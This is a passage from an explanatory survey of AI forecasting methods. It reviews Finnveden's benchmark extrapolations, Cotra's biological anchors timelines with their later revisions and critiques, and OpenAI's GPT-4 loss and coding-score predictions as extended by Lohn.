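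The reduction for software could have been larger. Finnveden said he would not be surprised if new designs or training methods made models 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years. But he also had to allow for the limited supply of data. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion tokens. He thought other web pages, the 40 million titles in Google Books, video and private sources such as email would allow at least ten times as much, but that having to use poorer data might make training up to ten times more expensive.

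He cited Ajeya Cotra's best guess that hardware prices would fall tenfold every eight or nine years, and thought a faster fall was plausible. The figures in the last row therefore come from applying two rough tenfold adjustments to a range that already spans a factor of ten.

Finnveden also considered the cost of using a model, which a training budget leaves out. OpenAI charged one cent for about 250 tokens from GPT-3. If the price rises in proportion to size, a model about 180 times larger would cost one cent per word. Freelance writers typically charged 3 to 30 cents per word. At one cent per word, the model would be too expensive for many small, menial tasks, at least while it was worse than a person at all of them. Finnveden expected better hardware and methods to cut the cost of use at least tenfold, which would keep a model with near-maximum benchmark scores below one cent per word.

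He expected such a model to automate customer service, personal assistance and routine research support, including copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing simple code. He said careful engineering could already automate some of this work with models of GPT-3's size.

Finnveden did not expect a model with near-maximum scores to be able to automate most economic activity. None of the tests comes close to the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can make long-term plans or have new scientific ideas. His best guess was that a model with near-maximum scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. He noted, however, that it would have roughly as many parameters as Cotra's median estimate for a model that could transform the economy.

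### PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times as much compute as GPT-3's. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (2022) added PaLM's scores to his 2020 graph without refitting the curves, so this was a fair test of his original forecast. Google had not reported PaLM's loss in a form he could use, so he inferred it from the model's size and data.

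Finnveden repeated the exercise in 2023 for Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, with curves fitted to PaLM as well as the GPT-3 models. Neither company had published its model's training compute. For PaLM 2, he used figures leaked to CNBC of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens, which imply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are consistent with Google's technical report, quoted in Willison (2023), which says that PaLM 2 is much smaller than PaLM but used more compute. For GPT-4, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

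| Model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM and PaLM 2 | SuperGLUE | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Completing passages, working out what a pronoun refers to, factual questions |
| GPT-4 | ARC (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading with arithmetic) |

PaLM 2's pattern of results was close enough to PaLM's that Finnveden reused his earlier comments. PaLM also made large gains on ANLI, a test on which GPT-3 had barely begun to improve, but Finnveden did not find these gains very surprising for performance that follows an S-curve.

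In all three cases the average was close to the trend. For PaLM, Finnveden called this amusing but gave it little weight, because a good result on SuperGLUE offset several poor ones and his weighting of the categories was arbitrary. PaLM 2's average fitted the trend for a training run somewhere between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He thought anything in that range was plausible given the leak, so the average could hardly have missed the trend by much.

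These results may also be slightly disappointing, because the curves describe the methods of 2020, and models with better methods should have beaten them at the same compute. PaLM came two years later, and Google said it had made some improvements. GPT-4 also benefited from training on instructions and human preferences. Finnveden concluded that PaLM was somewhat below trend and that GPT-4 might be too.

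GPT-4 used about 65 times the compute of GPT-3, so the checks cover a little under two of the five or six orders of magnitude in the main forecast. They are good evidence that scores kept rising at about the expected rate up to that point, but they don't show whether scores would have kept rising to the maximum without better methods.

### The Chinchilla correction and the date of saturation

Between the two checks, Finnveden had to deal with the discovery that developers had been splitting their compute badly. A better split gives a lower loss for the same compute, so a forecast based on loss becomes cheaper. (A forecast that starts from a fixed number of parameters, as Cotra's does, becomes more expensive, because each parameter needs more data.)

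In 2022 a commenter overlaid the old and new loss curves and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously required 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that this overstated the gain, because he had never used the simple compute law the commenter started from. The two sets of losses were also hard to compare, because the researchers had used different text and tokens.

For the 2023 check, Finnveden recalculated the axis with the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. The point at which his curve reached 90 percent of the maximum moved from about 10²⁸ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶. At his 2020 price, the cost fell from about $42 billion to $2 billion. That point was now 3.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, down from 4.5.

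The correction lowered the projected cost of training but increased the amount of data needed. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That is nearly 40 times the Common Crawl figure Finnveden had started from, and well beyond the tenfold increase he had felt confident about.

The cost estimate also depends heavily on what counts as "near-maximum". On an S-curve, 95 percent is a third further from the midpoint than 90 percent, and 99 percent is more than twice as far. In the discussion of the 2023 results, one commenter estimated that 90 percent was about one order of magnitude beyond the models of the day and 95 percent about three. If two orders of magnitude separate them, reaching 90 percent would cost about $2 billion at 2020 prices and reaching 95 percent about $200 billion. A difference of a few points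 in the target could therefore explain the whole gap between Finnveden's lowest and highest estimates.

Models neared the maximum score on some of the benchmarks with less compute than Finnveden had projected. He described the four benchmarks in GPT-4's technical report as almost saturated, meaning that models had little left to gain on them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That would have cost about $83 million at Finnveden's 2020 rate, less than a tenth of the $1 billion he had given as a minimum for near-maximum scores.

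This does not refute the minimum, which applied to the whole collection. OpenAI reported only four of the more than 20 benchmarks Finnveden had used, and GPT-4 was below his curve on two of them. Some developers had also beaten individual tests earlier by training a model specially on each one; the T5 model was already close to human scores on SuperGLUE in 2020. Finnveden had deliberately excluded such results. He would instead be impressed by a single model that reached human level on almost all the tests after seeing at most 100 examples of each.

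Nobody has scored that version of the forecast. Google reported PaLM 2's results with one example in the prompt instead of several, which lowers the scores and makes the comparison invalid. By 2022 researchers had moved on to harder tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, which Finnveden expected to be more informative. As of October 2025 the index to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* listed no check after 2023. Scores on several of the tests appear to have been near their maximum at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the compute at which the full set reached its maximum is unknown.

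### S-curves and broken power laws

Finnveden said in 2022 that he had never had a strong reason to use sigmoids. A commenter on his 2023 results argued that sigmoids extrapolate badly and recommended the broken power law from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). A broken power law is a series of ordinary power laws joined smoothly at points called breaks. On logarithmic axes it looks like a line that changes slope at each break.

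The simplest version for a benchmark has one break and starts at chance:

error = a + b × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here *x* is compute, or any other quantity that developers scale up, and *a* is the lowest error that scaling can reach. When *x* is far below *d*, the bracket is close to 1 and the error stays at *a* + *b*, the level of guessing. When *x* is far above *d*, the formula becomes *a* + *b* × (*x*/*d*)^(−*c*), an ordinary power law with a floor. The constant *f* sets how sharp the change between these two regimes is.

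Near the top, Finnveden's sigmoid behaves much like the broken power law, with the remaining error shrinking as a power law of compute. But an S-curve is symmetrical, so its single steepness parameter, *k*, controls both how fast a model rises above the level of guessing and how fast it approaches the maximum. In the broken power law, *f* governs the early rise and *c* the later one, so a model that improves quickly at first can still approach the maximum slowly. Finnveden found it plausible that the two speeds have little to do with each other. If so, he was inferring the top of each curve from data that mostly described the bottom and middle.

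Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 15 of 20 language tasks, and no rival was best on more than two. Ten of the tasks measured loss. The other ten were benchmark tasks from BIG-bench, and the formula predicted best on seven of them. They also fitted it to scores from the GPT-3 paper and predicted results for models more than ten times larger than those in the fit.

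The results show that a flexible curve beats several less flexible ones, but they don't show how much better it would have done on Finnveden's problem. None of the four rival formulas was the plain sigmoid he used, and the 20 tasks involved varying the amount of training data for a given model, while he varied the compute. A flexible curve also needs more data. If the score expected from chance is known, the version above has four constants to fit, twice as many as his sigmoid, and he had only eight noisy points in each category.

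The formula also helps little in predicting sudden jumps. Caballero and colleagues trained a model on four-digit addition and found a break at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. A forecaster who had seen only the flat part would have had no warning of the jump, and the same would have been true for ANLI in 2020, whichever curve Finnveden had chosen.

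*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that flat beginnings like this are common, and that most methods still estimate a single best-fitting curve. A single curve gives a false sense of precision when several shapes fit the same eight points. Finnveden partly addressed this by drawing two kinds of curve and giving a wide range of costs.

### Whether the scores measure useful work

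The most thorough criticism under the original post came from a natural-language processing researcher who had worked on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. The researcher mostly accepted the curves but doubted whether a higher score on these tests means a model can do more paid work, and gave three main reasons.

The first was accountability. Employees often have to follow rules, explain their decisions and answer for mistakes. When a company automates a decision, the responsibility falls on whoever built or runs the system, so the company may demand higher reliability than it would from an employee. Finnveden replied that industry had been automating work for centuries with machines that can't be held accountable. He accepted that standards might be somewhat higher for a model whose reasons are hard to inspect, but doubted they would be drastically higher, and asked for an example outside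 criminal justice.

The critic gave journalism as an example. A model that can write a convincing article can do only part of a reporter's job, which also includes deciding what is news, persuading people to talk, judging whom to believe and keeping promises to sources. Finnveden agreed, and did not think GPT-3 with a million times the compute could do jobs of this kind as well as a person.

The second objection concerned software. A customer-service agent has to look up an account, apply company policy and issue a refund, and ordinary software can fail badly if one component sends it slightly wrong input. To automate this work, a company must first give the model a well-defined way to carry out every permitted action. The critic suspected that a company that had done this could often put the same options on a web page, and would have little need of a conversational model.

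Finnveden thought that once models could handle ambiguous language, connecting them to other software would take less than a year of engineering. He also thought an error rate between 0.1 and 1 percent was acceptable for many tasks. At that rate, someone who orders lunch every day would get the wrong order about once a year, and users can check important emails before the assistant sends them.

The third objection is that a human score of 90 percent on these benchmarks may reflect only how far people agree. The scores come from people who answer short questions with no context and little at stake, and who often disagree about what a question means. Once a model reaches the human score, the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, a limit the critic called a noise ceiling. Finnveden had set his maximum about 5 percent above the human score, so part of the range he was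 extrapolating into may have contained no information about ability.

Finnveden answered that the designers of many tests had removed the easy questions, so 90 percent on most of them should correspond to at least 99 percent in ordinary use. The critic objected that researchers choose benchmarks that are convenient to run and allow steady progress, and that a model could score well on earlier tests of this type and then fail on simple examples within five minutes of someone playing with it. Finnveden replied that such failures come mostly from models trained specially for one test, and that a model that sees only a few examples has less opportunity to learn a test's quirks.

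Events since then support each of them on different jobs. Finnveden's view has held up for research support, which came sooner than his curves required. OpenAI's programming model Codex and Copilot, the coding assistant built on it, came out in 2021, long before any model had near-maximum scores on his tests. People now routinely use chatbots to copy-edit, summarise and write routine code. Users can check the results of these tasks, so neither accountability nor perfect reliability matters much.

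Customer service fits the critic's account better. Companies use language models to answer routine enquiries, but they still employ people for cases that need judgement or an exception to the rules. Personal assistance falls in between. Models could draft emails long before companies trusted them to book travel or spend money for a user, which requires acting reliably in other firms' software.

Finnveden also correctly predicted how developers would make the models useful. He told the critic that nobody would automate a job by showing a huge model ten examples. He expected developers to train models further for the work, perhaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and saw benchmarks only as a rough sign of the underlying model's capability. ChatGPT's developers did train it further on human feedback, which helps explain why some of the jobs on his list changed so early. This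 further training also made the scores he extrapolated a poor guide to when those jobs would change.

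## Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would be affordable

Finnveden estimated the cost of reaching given test scores. Earlier in 2020, Ajeya Cotra had forecast when anyone could afford a much larger goal, transformative AI (TAI), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. By transformative AI she meant software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In economic terms, if people used the software wherever it was profitable, the world economy's annual growth would have to rise roughly tenfold, from 2–3 percent to 20–30 percent.

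The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, though Cotra warned readers not to take it as his view. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She then estimated the year when someone would be able and willing to buy that much compute.

### From the brain to a compute requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra had no curve to extend. She used biology as a guide instead. Her main formula is:

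training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning the time in which it does as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is ten times her central estimate for the human brain, an allowance for the state of neural network design in 2020.
- P is the number of parameters. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and from this ratio she got about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain.
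- K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. K and α come from scaling laws.
- H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change to its behaviour helped.

The horizon is very short for a model that predicts text, because each next-token prediction can be scored immediately. If a model is learning to run a company, it might take months to tell whether a decision was good, so each data point would require months of operation. Because the horizon H multiplies all the other factors, doubling it doubles the compute.

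Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her median requirement therefore ranges from about 10³¹ FLOP with a short horizon to about 10³⁸ with a long one. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, even the lower figure corresponds to 32 million years of experience. The two figures differ by a factor of ten million, which is the ratio of about four months to one second.

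Cotra argued for long horizons on the grounds that natural selection shaped human abilities over generations that lasted many years, and a transformative model might need abilities that only such slow feedback can produce. Her argument for short horizons was that models with them could already do a lot of paid work. She thought methods close to those of 2020 could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of economically valuable labour, and her examples included the jobs that Finnveden later listed.

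Cotra described how developers could build a model for customer service. They would train it on text from the internet and then on transcripts of calls, let it answer live calls with a person ready to step in, and improve it with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. Two years later, developers used much the same sequence to make chatbots. Her forecast of how short-horizon models would become useful was good, but it has little bearing on whether they could multiply economic growth by ten.

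Short, medium and long horizons give three of Cotra's six hypotheses, and she put most weight on these. She called the others anchors too:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is under a billion, but with the running cost of a brain.
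- The evolution anchor is the computation that the nervous systems of all animals performed over the history of evolution.

She combined the six into one probability distribution and kept back 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are too low.

### From the requirement to a date

The second half of the forecast depends on three trends: what compute costs, how much of it better methods save, and how much a developer will spend. Cotra's main assumptions in 2020 were:

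| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Compute per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years |
| Compute for the most expensive final training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Growth in that spending | Doubles every two years at first, then slows |
| Ceiling on spending | 1 percent of GDP in the largest economy, growing 3 percent a year |
| Algorithmic progress | The compute required halves every 2 to 3.5 years |

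Willingness to spend is the least technical of these. Cotra estimated it by asking how much a company would pay for a whole project if it expected a transformative model at the end, and what share of the money would go on the final training run. She based her ceiling, 1 percent of GDP, on national megaprojects. This ceiling is the source of the $233 billion threshold in Epoch AI's forecast of training costs, and it is high by historical standards. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak annual spending at 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8 percent for the Apollo programme. Those sums covered each entire programme, while Cotra's 1 percent covers only the compute for a single run.

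The calculation for 2050 goes as follows:

1. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion would pass the ceiling in the early 2040s, so a developer in 2050 spends the maximum. At 3 percent growth, $233 billion in 2021 becomes about $550 billion.
2. The 25 years from 2025 contain ten halvings of the price. A dollar therefore buys 1,024 times as much as in 2025, or about 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 2.3 × 10³² FLOP.
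4. Over the same 25 years, better methods cut the requirement by a factor of 140 if it halves every 3.5 years, and by 5,800 if it halves every two. The run is then worth between 3 × 10³⁴ and 1.3 × 10³⁶ FLOP at the efficiency of 2020.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ is about 3 × 10³⁴. A developer in 2050 could afford to train a short-horizon model many times over but could not afford a long-horizon one, and there is about an even chance that the budget is large enough for transformative AI. Cotra's full calculation put that chance at 46 percent. Her overall median, the date by which she thought transformative AI was as likely as not, was also 2050.

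Modest changes to the inputs had a large effect on Cotra's forecast. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability she gave for 2036 was 18 percent on her best guess, 2 percent on conservative assumptions and 45 percent on aggressive ones.

Daniel Dewey made a similar but shorter estimate in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), relying heavily on Cotra's data. He took budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and assumed that a dollar would buy 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP at some point in the following 20 to 50 years, up from about 10¹⁷ in 2020. Multiplying the budgets by the FLOP per dollar gives training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

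Dewey then estimated that a model would need between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters to match the brain on any task that takes a person a second or less. He meant this as an upper bound. He concluded that future runs had a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the tasks that are hardest to train for. He left out algorithmic progress, which made the estimate more cautious than Cotra's. But his estimate of the data such a model would need ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points, and those 14 orders of magnitude are too wide a range to rule out much.

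### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forward by ten years, to 2040. Part of the reason was that she had overestimated the price of compute. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists three corrections:

- Cotra had based her figures on Nvidia's V100 chip, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful.
- She had used rental prices, and large companies pay two to three times less.
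- She had assumed that developers use a third of a chip's top speed, and they had since reached about half.

Together these make compute between 6 and 13.5 times cheaper. Her new figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, is 9.5 times the old one.

In the calculation above, making compute 9.5 times cheaper brings the date forward by only two to five years, so other changes caused most of the ten-year shift. Cotra had begun to picture transformative AI as a system that could automate most AI research, which is a lower bar. She also gave more weight to short horizons after larger models had kept improving for two more years. But she became less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025, which pushed her forecast later.

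### Spending and hardware prices

Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about existential risks. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected this spending to double only every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their figures into Cotra's model, the median date moved to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow so slowly.

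The $35 million forecast was too low even before the year it referred to had begun. In 2023, Amodei said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million. Cotra's $1 billion forecast for 2025 may have been somewhat high for the compute of one final run. In early 2023, Epoch AI expected $380 million for 2025, with a 90 percent range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. But in 2020, when the largest known runs cost a few million dollars, Cotra got the general direction right, which people with strong forecasting records failed to do two years later with more data.

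Nobody has tested the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Those clusters also run experiments and serve customers, so the figure is little evidence of what one training run costs. But it weakens the objection that no one would ever devote such a share of the economy to AI computing.

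Cotra's forecast was less accurate on the level of hardware prices than on their trend. By 2023 the best chips delivered around 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, ten times what she originally expected for 2025 and slightly more than her revised figure. Her assumption that prices halve every two and a half years matches the historical rate that Epoch AI found for graphics chips in general. A one-off tenfold error equals about eight years of falling prices at that rate, but unlike an error in the rate, it doesn't grow with time.

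### Algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She expected some readers to want to assume faster progress than the study found.

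Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later estimated the rate of algorithmic progress directly for language, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year. Their 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, so the annual gain could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

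Newer estimates are higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gain at about sixfold a year, again with a very wide range. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls.

| Estimate | Annual gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
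| Cotra's assumption | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, predicting text | About 3 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | About 6 times |
| MIRI researcher, catch-up progress | 16 to 60 times |

These figures measure different things. The catch-up rate probably overstates how fast a transformative model is becoming cheaper, because a developer trying to match last year's best model can study it and train on its answers, while a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. Ho and colleagues counted only improvements to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They also warned against extending their trend. It implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the largest gain they observed was less than half that, and some improvements work only at large scale.

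Even the lowest estimate for language, a threefold gain each year, makes Cotra's forecast much earlier. With her other 2020 inputs unchanged, a developer reaches the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in the mid-2030s, compared with 2044 to 2050 under her own rates of progress.

Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the report in 2022, came to a similar diagnosis in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared forecasts by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who built an updated model, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on spending growth and hardware prices. But they expected effective compute, which counts better methods as extra hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress explains most of the gap, since they had assumed a gain of 30 percent a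 year and the measured gain was 200 percent. Longer training runs, which neither had modelled, also contributed.

Alexander explains the error by arguing that researchers had already made most of the available improvements on the easy problem of matching AlexNet, while many remained for frontier models. If he is right, Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction, because she had assumed that efficiency would improve more slowly on a harder and more general task.

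When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the predicted date of human-level AI moved to 2030. Alexander considers this a point in the method's favour because it matches what many forecasters now expect. This is weak support because 2030 has not arrived, and agreement among forecasters who look at the same trends does not show that the prediction is correct.

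### Whether the brain constrains the answer

The required compute is the hardest input to check, because no model has yet multiplied economic growth by ten. The evidence so far clearly counts against only one anchor, the lifetime anchor in its simplest form. PaLM and GPT-4 both took more than the anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and neither transformed the economy. Cotra had expected this anchor to be too low and had reduced the probability of such small requirements.

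Alexander also tries to score the horizon length. He cites the research group METR, which had found by early 2026 that models could do tasks that take people an hour or more, and infers that a horizon of seconds is too short for a transformative model. But METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's H is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. A model that learned mainly by predicting one token at a time may still complete a task that takes people hours. If anything, such a model is evidence that short-horizon training is less limited than Cotra feared.

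Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the most fundamental criticism, arguing that comparisons with the brain do not constrain the answer at all. In his view, brains and neural networks use computation so differently that a forecaster can learn little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no smooth trend in efficiency would capture.

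*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 retrospective, turns this into an argument about estimation. If a forecaster multiplies five quantities and each is off by a factor of two, some of the errors cancel and the result is typically off by a factor between four and five, which is acceptable for a rough estimate. This works only if every quantity has some connection to the thing being estimated, because an unrelated quantity can throw the result off by any amount.

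Alexander and his critic disagreed about the evolution anchor, in which nematodes (tiny worms) account for more than 90 percent of the computation. Alexander admired the calculation, but his critic thought it showed that the method produces numbers whether or not they matter, since the nervous systems of individual worms have no bearing on how hard it is to build a mind.

Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly affect the result. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates. The critic compares this to an economist who averages in the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens, then notes that they offset each other. The offset protects the average, but it gives no reason to trust the middle anchor, which Yudkowsky disputed. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, had also directed his main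 criticism at what he called the report's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, offered a different defence in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He valued the method for the limits it sets. In his reading, Cotra calculated when developers could afford to reach transformative AI through scale alone, and a better idea could get them there sooner. He agreed with most of the critics' specific objections. His defence is reasonable, but it makes the report much less useful, because an upper bound of 2050 is compatible with transformative AI in 2027 or 2045, and people who planned around the median needed to know which was more likely.

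Yudkowsky has done better on the date so far. He argued that either the existing approach would succeed early or, if it would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. Forecasters have since moved towards his shorter timelines. Alexander thinks they moved because deep learning succeeded quickly, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had predicted. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts the extra computation that newer models use while answering as a new paradigm. A reader replied that this computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace growth in training compute for long.

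The rest of the method has lasted better than the anchors. The same critic says that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model but replaced its brain-based requirement with his own estimate. This keeps the calculation of what developers can afford and makes the disputed judgement explicit.

Even so, a forecaster who accepts Cotra's structure should allow for more uncertainty than she did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, pointed out that she gave a probability distribution for the required compute but used single values for the rates at which prices fall and methods improve, which compound every year. Her best guess was about an 8 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, and a range of rates as wide as the one Ho and colleagues later measured would have raised it.

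## Forecasts of GPT-4's loss and of coding scores at higher budgets

A developer can use its own measurements to make a much narrower forecast than Cotra's, about one model that it is already training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of GPT-4's loss and one of its score on programming problems. OpenAI made them because a training run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. The engineers had to tune small models and rely on the results carrying over to the large one.

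### What OpenAI predicted

For the loss, OpenAI trained a series of small models with GPT-4's methods and fitted the power law with a floor that Henighan and colleagues had used for images:

loss = *a* × compute^*b* + *c*

Here *c* is the floor and *b* is negative. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The models in the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without partial results, and reported that it matched the final loss "with high accuracy".

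If GPT-4's training run cost about $100 million, the largest model used in the fit cost about $10,000. The lowest part of the prediction that Amodei recalls from 2019 and 2020 also went from $10,000 to $100 million. The forecast is good evidence that a trend in loss can hold over that range. But OpenAI published only a graph, without the fitted constants, the amount of compute or the size of the error, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

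The second forecast used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. Software runs the function against a set of tests, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of log pass rate) = *α* × compute^(−*k*)

The average is over a group of problems, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. The left side is zero if the model always succeeds, and it grows as success becomes rarer.

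A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The published graph shows the third easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

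OpenAI gave no reason for that miss. It may have happened because the formula sets no minimum error rate, so it predicts almost perfect results on easy problems. A few badly worded problems or faulty tests would then be enough to keep a model below the prediction.

The 15 excluded problems are a more serious gap, because a developer most wants predictions for tasks that its small models can't do at all. OpenAI also reported no advance predictions for the exams it gave GPT-4. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers, while the earlier GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent.

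On some tasks, extending the curve from smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models do worse. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds even when the outcome suggests the opposite. Someone who risks $100 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision even if they win. Accuracy on this task had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cited the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

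### From GPT-4's curve to a trillion dollars

Lohn (2023) extended OpenAI's coding curve to much larger budgets in *Scaling AI*, a December brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. He used the curve from OpenAI's published graph, which covers only the 23 problems in the third easiest group.

Lohn converted compute to dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million and treating all of it as the cost of compute for the final run. He calculated that this would buy between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Amazon's cloud prices, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. He then converted the average logarithm back into a percentage.

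| Cost of the final training run | Lohn's pass rate | OpenAI's formula, drawn through Lohn's first two figures |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 74% |
| $1 billion | About 80% | 82% |
| $1 trillion | Just over 91% | 94% |

CSET's summary of the brief rounds these figures to 65, 75, 80 and 90 percent. Lohn's figures do not quite fit a single power law. The last column shows the results of OpenAI's formula when it is fitted exactly to Lohn's figures for $10 million and $100 million. At $1 trillion, the formula's result is about three points higher than Lohn's.

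A small difference of three points in the predicted score corresponds to an enormous difference in the predicted budget. Lohn calculated that reaching 94.4 percent through scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars. The formula in the last column gives about $1.6 trillion, hundreds of times less. Neither figure is a useful estimate, because the curve is nearly flat at that score and its data end at $100 million.

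Lohn's percentages are also geometric means, calculated by averaging logarithms and then undoing the logarithm, so low values pull them down more than they would an ordinary benchmark score. If a model passes one problem in 90 percent of attempts and another in 10 percent, its ordinary average is 50 percent but its geometric mean is 30 percent. The choice of problems has the opposite effect, because the 23 problems are easier than the benchmark as a whole. GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on all of HumanEval, compared with 74 percent on Lohn's curve, and Lohn suggested that the wider set of problems might explain the difference.

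He concluded that more spending brings sharply diminishing returns, at least in technical performance, though he allowed that a small improvement might produce a valuable ability. He pointed out that the record on HumanEval was already 94.4 percent in November 2023, higher than his curve reached at $1 trillion. The system that set the record used GPT-4 with adaptations for programming.

### How models passed 90 percent

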